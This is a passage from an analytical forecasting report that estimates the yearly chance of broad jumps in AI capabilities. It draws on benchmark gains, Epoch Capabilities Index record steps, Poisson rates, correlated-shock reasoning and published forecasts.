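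| Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Opus 4.6 | 9 of 12 | 3 of 6 | 16.7 | 1.00 | yes | borderline | no |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 of 31 | 13 of 25 | 8.5 | 0.52 | yes | no | no |

Five releases meet the loose definition. Two meet the working definition, and Mythos Preview may be a third, depending on how Anthropic rounds one score. Only GPT-4 meets the strict definition, by a margin of one test, with 11 of its 16 gains at 1.0 or more.

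Changing what the releases are compared with matters more than changing the threshold. The next table compares them with the best earlier score from any developer and with the trend. No one has published a trend prediction for each benchmark, so the last column uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). That column compares GPT-4 and o1 with the older trend line for non-reasoning models, and the other releases with the line for reasoning models.

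| Release | Gained 0.5 or more over the best earlier score | ECI points above the trend |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1 of 29 | no score |
| GPT-4 | 4 of 7 | 3.2 |
| o1 | no count | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 10 | −2.6 |
| o3 | 0 of 2 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | no count | −0.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4 of 9 | no score |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 24 | 0.7 |

When releases are compared with the best earlier scores, GPT-4 meets the loose definition, and no release with a count meets the working one. o1 is the only model in the table at least 6.3 points above the trend line, which is how far above it a model must be to score 0.5 log-odds more than expected on a benchmark with a slope of 0.08. A single index can't show whether o1's surplus was broad, and the benchmark counts suggest it was rather uneven.

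### From counts to rates

GPT-3 appeared about six and a half years ago. Dividing the number of events by 6.5 gives a yearly rate. If jumps happen at random at a constant average rate, they follow a Poisson distribution, and the chance of at least one in a given year is:

1 − exp(−rate)

| Events in 6.5 years | Definition | Rate per year | 95% interval for the rate | Chance of at least one in a year |
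|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strict | 0.15 | 0.004–0.86 | 14% |
| 2 | Working | 0.31 | 0.04–1.11 | 26% |
| 3 | Working, with Mythos Preview | 0.46 | 0.10–1.35 | 37% |
| 5 | Loose | 0.77 | 0.25–1.80 | 54% |

The intervals are exact. For three events, the lower limit is the rate at which three or more would have had a 2.5% chance of occurring in the period, and the upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would have had the same chance. The yearly chance of a broad jump could therefore be anywhere between 9% and 74%, a range so wide that it is nearly useless as a forecast. Measured against the best earlier scores, no broad jumps occurred, but even that count is compatible with a rate of up to 0.57 a year.

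The intervals also account only for chance variation. They don't include uncertainty about how to define a broad jump, and they depend on the assumptions that the rate was constant and that one jump didn't affect the chance of another.

The rates are probably too high, because the period opens with GPT-3. Starting at a jump guarantees that the count includes at least one, however rare jumps really are. The usual correction is to leave out the opening event and keep the full 6.5 years. The counts of two, three and five events then become one, two and four, and the yearly chances fall to 14%, 26% and 46%.

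Choosing famous releases has a similar effect. People remember GPT-3 and GPT-4 because they improved so much at once, so a list of landmarks contains far more broad jumps than a random sample of releases would. Two or three of the seven releases in the first table are broad jumps, but that share is a poor guide to the next seven models. Epoch AI had index scores for 168 models released between January 2023 and June 2026, and most of them set no record. Starting the count in 2020 creates the same problem, because that year was chosen for GPT-3's large improvement.

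But a list of famous releases can also miss large jumps by companies that are catching up. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on the ECI in October 2026, up from 157 for Gemini 3.8 Flash in early September, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That nine-point rise is larger than the amount by which o1 exceeded the trend, although the earlier score came from Google's smaller, cheaper Flash line. Argon still ranked behind three models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

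### Seventeen steps at the frontier

Counting every model that set a new record avoids choosing releases by their fame. Epoch AI's September 2026 data contain 17 new records between GPT-4, which scored 126.2, and Claude Fable 5. GPT-4 is the starting point and isn't one of the 17, so the count doesn't begin with a guaranteed event.

| New leader | Released | ECI | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 0.3 |
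| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 1.2 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
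| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 3.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 0.8 |

The median step is about two points, which raises the log-odds by 0.16 on a benchmark with a slope of 0.08 and by 0.41 on one with a slope of 0.21. A typical new leader therefore falls short of the 0.5 threshold on both. Only the steps to o1-mini and o1 exceed four points, and together they account for 35% of the rise from GPT-4 to Fable 5.

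A third large step came in November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, up from the previous high of 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. They call the jump notable and above the earlier trend, but note that it is only one data point. There have been three steps of more than four points since March 2023, or 0.80 a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one in a year is 55%.

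The count also depends heavily on which earlier model each release is compared with. Comparing each model with the best earlier one from its own company gives 13 steps of more than four points by mid-August 2026 (four at OpenAI, five at Anthropic and four at Google). Comparing each with the best earlier model from any company gives two over the same period.

The jumps to o1-mini and o1 came three months apart and from the same new training method, so it makes more sense to count them as one jump that OpenAI released in stages. With Fable 5.2, that makes two broad jumps in 3.7 years, a rate of 0.54 a year, which implies a 42% chance of at least one in a given year.

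In a late-2026 comment in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist separates the frontier by company and finds that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, though the overall frontier didn't speed up twice. The blogger suggests that Anthropic's change may be the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later.

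Epoch's scores are consistent with this timing. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5, and by about 23 a year from then until Fable 5. These figures use only the end points, and the second period lasts just over six months, so they are weak evidence about the cause. But if nostalgebraist is right, the jumps of 2024 to 2026 have largely one cause, and there have been about two since GPT-3: larger pre-training runs and reinforcement learning on reasoning. That is 0.31 causes a year over 6.5 years, even if each lifted many releases.

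Measurement error makes the individual steps less certain than they appear in the table. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 by convention, so the interval for o1-mini, 133.0 to 138.0, puts the first large step between 3.0 and 8.0 points. If the errors in the two scores behind the second step are independent, that step is between about 3.8 and 9.9 points. Either step could therefore be below four points. Their total is much more certain, at 10.9 to 13.7 points, because an error in o1-mini's score makes one step too large and the other too small by the same amount. This is another reason to treat the two steps as one event.

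Noise can also make a large step look small. The measured rise to GPT-5.5 Pro is 3.2 points, but under the same assumption the true rise could be anywhere from slightly negative to about seven points.

Small steps can even appear or disappear depending on the data used. Fable 5 took the lead in the September data, but not in the data behind Epoch AI's analysis of how long each model led, where it scored 161.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3.

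The measured size of large steps can also change. Astra scored 166 in Lee's analysis after its launch but 169 by late October, and Fable 5.1 went from 164 to 166. Fable 5.2's score of 174 is about six points above the September trend line, but two or three of those points may come from the change in scale, because 174 belongs to the later, higher set of scores. The five-point step from Astra to Fable 5.2 is more reliable because both scores come from the same report.

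### More releases, smaller steps

GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, according to Epoch AI. The next-longest lead was o1's, at 98 days, and the median lead since GPT-4 is about seven weeks. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, in The Decoder, interprets this as a sign of fiercer competition, with smaller, more frequent jumps.

Steps can get smaller without progress slowing. At the reasoning models' pace of 14 points a year, seven weeks of progress is 1.9 points, almost exactly the median step. At that pace, it would take 104 days without a new leader to produce a four-point step, and since o1 no model has led for that long. A large step now requires either faster progress than the trend or an unusually long gap between leaders.

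Measuring the rise in the record over fixed half-years removes the effect of release frequency:

| Half-year ending in mid- | Rise in the record | Largest single step |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 0.0 | none |
| March 2024 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| September 2024 | 10.1 | 6.6 |
| March 2025 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| September 2025 | 7.3 | 2.5 |
| March 2026 | 8.6 | 2.8 |

The half-year to March 2026 had no step above three points, yet the record rose more than it did in the half-year that included the finished o1. Since 2024, a company that updates its software twice a year would have seen a large improvement each time, while someone following every release would have seen two dramatic improvements and then many modest ones. The number of jumps depends on how often someone looks, so a yearly rate means little unless it specifies that interval.

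The fixed windows are flawed too, because an arbitrary boundary can separate two related steps, as it does here with o1-mini and o1.

### Why breadth changes the odds

How likely many benchmarks are to jump together depends almost entirely on whether their gains share a cause.

Suppose there are ten benchmarks and each has a 10% chance of a large gain in the next three months. If the gains are independent, the chance that at least eight of the ten jump together is:

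45 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9² + 10 × 0.1⁹ × 0.9 + 0.1¹⁰ = 0.00000037

That is about four in ten million.

Now suppose there is an 8% chance of a common shock, such as a new training method. Each benchmark has a 90% chance of a large gain if the shock happens and a 3% chance if it doesn't. The chance for any one benchmark is still 0.08 × 0.9 + 0.92 × 0.03, or about 10%. But if the shock happens, there is a 93% chance that at least eight of the ten benchmarks show large gains, so the overall chance is 0.08 × 0.93, or about 7%. A sweeping advance is therefore about 200,000 times as likely as in the first case, although the two cases look the same when each benchmark is examined separately.

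A third case is closer to a concentrated gain. Five of the benchmarks test mathematics and coding, the other five test everything else, and each group has an independent 8% chance of a shock.

| What causes the gains | Chance for each benchmark | At least one of ten jumps | At least eight jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate causes for every benchmark | 10% | 65% | 0.00004% |
| One shock for each group of five | 10% | 38% | 0.6% |
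| One shock for all ten | 10% | 32% | 7% |

A common cause makes both quiet periods and broad jumps more likely. If one shock drives all ten benchmarks, no benchmark jumps in 68% of three-month periods, compared with 35% if each benchmark has its own causes. A long period without jumps is therefore weak evidence that the next change will be small.

The 8% chance of a shock in any three months is invented, but it is close to the 7% implied by two broad jumps in 6.5 years. The 90% chance that a shock produces a large gain on each benchmark is harder to defend. GPT-4 improved by the threshold amount on 94% of its benchmarks, compared with 63% for o1 and 52% for Astra. If the chance per benchmark is 60% instead, at least eight of ten benchmarks jump in 17% of shocks, and the chance of a broad jump in any three months falls from 7% to 1.3%. Reasoning training looks more like this weaker shock,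 at least across a mixed set of benchmarks.

### How well researchers can predict scores

Jumps in benchmark scores would matter less if researchers could predict them, because people could prepare. The average score over many tasks is much easier to predict than the score on a single task. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI fitted curves to the scores of smaller models and used them to predict the scores of models trained with ten times as much computing power. On average, his predictions were off by about 6 percentage points for the average score on the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, and by about 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks.

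If errors on the 23 tasks were independent, averaging would shrink an 18-point error to about 4 points. If the errors were all the same size and in the same direction, averaging wouldn't shrink them at all. The actual figure of 6 points is much closer to the first case, which suggests that most of the surprises were specific to one task, with a small shared part. This inference is rough because the 18-point figure covers a wider set of tasks than the 23.

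Scores on individual tasks are hard to predict partly because of multiple-choice scoring. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) follows individual questions across families of models. A model's probability for the right answer tends to rise fairly steadily with computing power, but its score also depends on the probability it gives to the wrong options, which fluctuates.

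Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 10% and the most likely wrong one 8%, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives the same two options 20% and 25%. Its loss on the right answer is lower, at 1.61 rather than 2.30, but it gets the question wrong. Over many questions and benchmarks, such reversals partly cancel out, which helps explain why averages are more predictable.

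Predictions of this kind usually rest on very little data. A developer may have only three to five models trained in the same way, and a curve fitted to them applies only to that training recipe. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* pools many model families instead. It assumes that families differ in how efficiently they turn computing power into general ability, but that models of equal ability get similar scores whatever their family. The method can therefore predict scores on a hard task from scores on easier ones. It can't predict when a developer will find a more efficient training recipe, which is the usual source of a jump.

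Reinforcement learning produced the largest steps on the ECI, but loss-based forecasts don't account for it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that pre-training loss can forecast a model's strength after pre-training but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. The figures from his article, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), show how much this leaves out. The index here is Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

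| Model | Pre-training loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A forecaster who knew every model's loss would have predicted almost no difference between GPT-4o and o1, and would have expected GPT-4.5 to beat o3. OpenAI's accurate prediction of part of GPT-4's performance in 2023 is therefore limited reassurance, since it shows only that a company can foresee the results of scaling up a method it already uses. Broad jumps from a larger pre-training run may be predictable, at least to the company doing the training, but those from a new method may not be.

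### Published forecasts of a jump

Forecasters have published few estimates that match any of these definitions. The most useful is implicit in the prediction interval that Epoch AI draws around its trend line. By construction, the next record-setting model has a 5% chance of landing above the top of the 90% interval. For early December 2026 that means a score above 175, or about six points over the line. With about seven new leaders a year, the chance that at least one does so is:

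1 − 0.95⁷ = 30%

This is close to the 26% from two broad jumps in 6.5 years, but the match is partly luck. The calculation treats the releases as independent, although an error in the line would affect all of them, and it covers the level of the index, not the breadth of the gains.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* treats Claude Mythos Preview as a sudden jump and asks whether it began a faster trend. On Anthropic's own index, the company's progress in the two months before Mythos Preview was worth about seven months at the earlier pace, so the title exaggerates a little. Todd is more doubtful in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. The frontier stayed near its old trend line for the next few months, which supports Todd's view, but Fable 5.2 weakened his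 case in November.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, considered whether an OpenAI release would be a step change that kept a majority lead for at least four weeks. It thought the four-week requirement would be the hardest to meet, because developers were releasing models every two to six weeks and rivals had stronger models they hadn't yet released. Such a forecast depends partly on when competitors release their models. GPT-4 would have met the requirement easily, but an equally large advance today might lose its lead within a month.

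### Are past releases a fair guide?

The case for using the record is that the jumps in it had several sources. GPT-3 and GPT-4 came mainly from larger pre-training runs, o1 from reinforcement learning, and Mythos Preview, by Anthropic's account, from a collection of human research advances. Another jump therefore doesn't depend on repeating any particular discovery. The frontier has also risen surprisingly steadily. It gained almost 20 points in the 18 months between o1 and Fable 5, with no single step above 3.2, despite changes of leader, training method and company. Anyone who predicts a much higher rate has to explain why so much money and effort produced such steady gains.

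There is good reason to expect more jumps than the record suggests, because AI now helps to build AI, which it barely did in 2020. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports an outside finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the whole field sped up that much and jumps became twice as frequent, the chance of at least one jump in a given year, based on two in 6.5 years, would rise from 26% to 46%.

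That finding comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. A delayed gain from reinforcement learning, which is nostalgebraist's explanation, would also make Anthropic faster than it was a year ago, but the effect might not last or spread to companies that have already had that gain.

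Companies also hold back models, so a jump can occur before the public sees it. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) points out that Kaplan's article mentions an internal Anthropic model at 186.3 on the company's index, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. One reply calls this on trend, since Anthropic's recent pace would have reached about 185 by mid-November. The model may well be on trend inside the company, but customers would still see a jump of about seven points if Anthropic released it now.

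Other changes should make recorded jumps rarer. When releases are more frequent, each one improves too little to clear the threshold. Saturation removes benchmarks whose scores could have risen together, and the new ones lean towards technical work. The move from answering at once to reasoning at length may also have been a one-time gain. If the contingent explanation is right, a fall in spending would make broad gains less likely.

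The record is a better guide to how often a company will leap past its own last model than to how often the whole field will leap. Companies' leaps past their own models have happened repeatedly, at several companies and for different reasons. The only candidates for a field-wide leap are o1 and perhaps Fable 5.2, too few to show whether such leaps are becoming more common. A yearly chance of between a quarter and a half seems reasonable for a broad jump over the maker's previous model, leaning towards the upper end because of evidence that development has sped up. The estimate for a broad jump over the best earlier scores from every company should be much lower, since there has been no such jump among the releases with enough scores to check.
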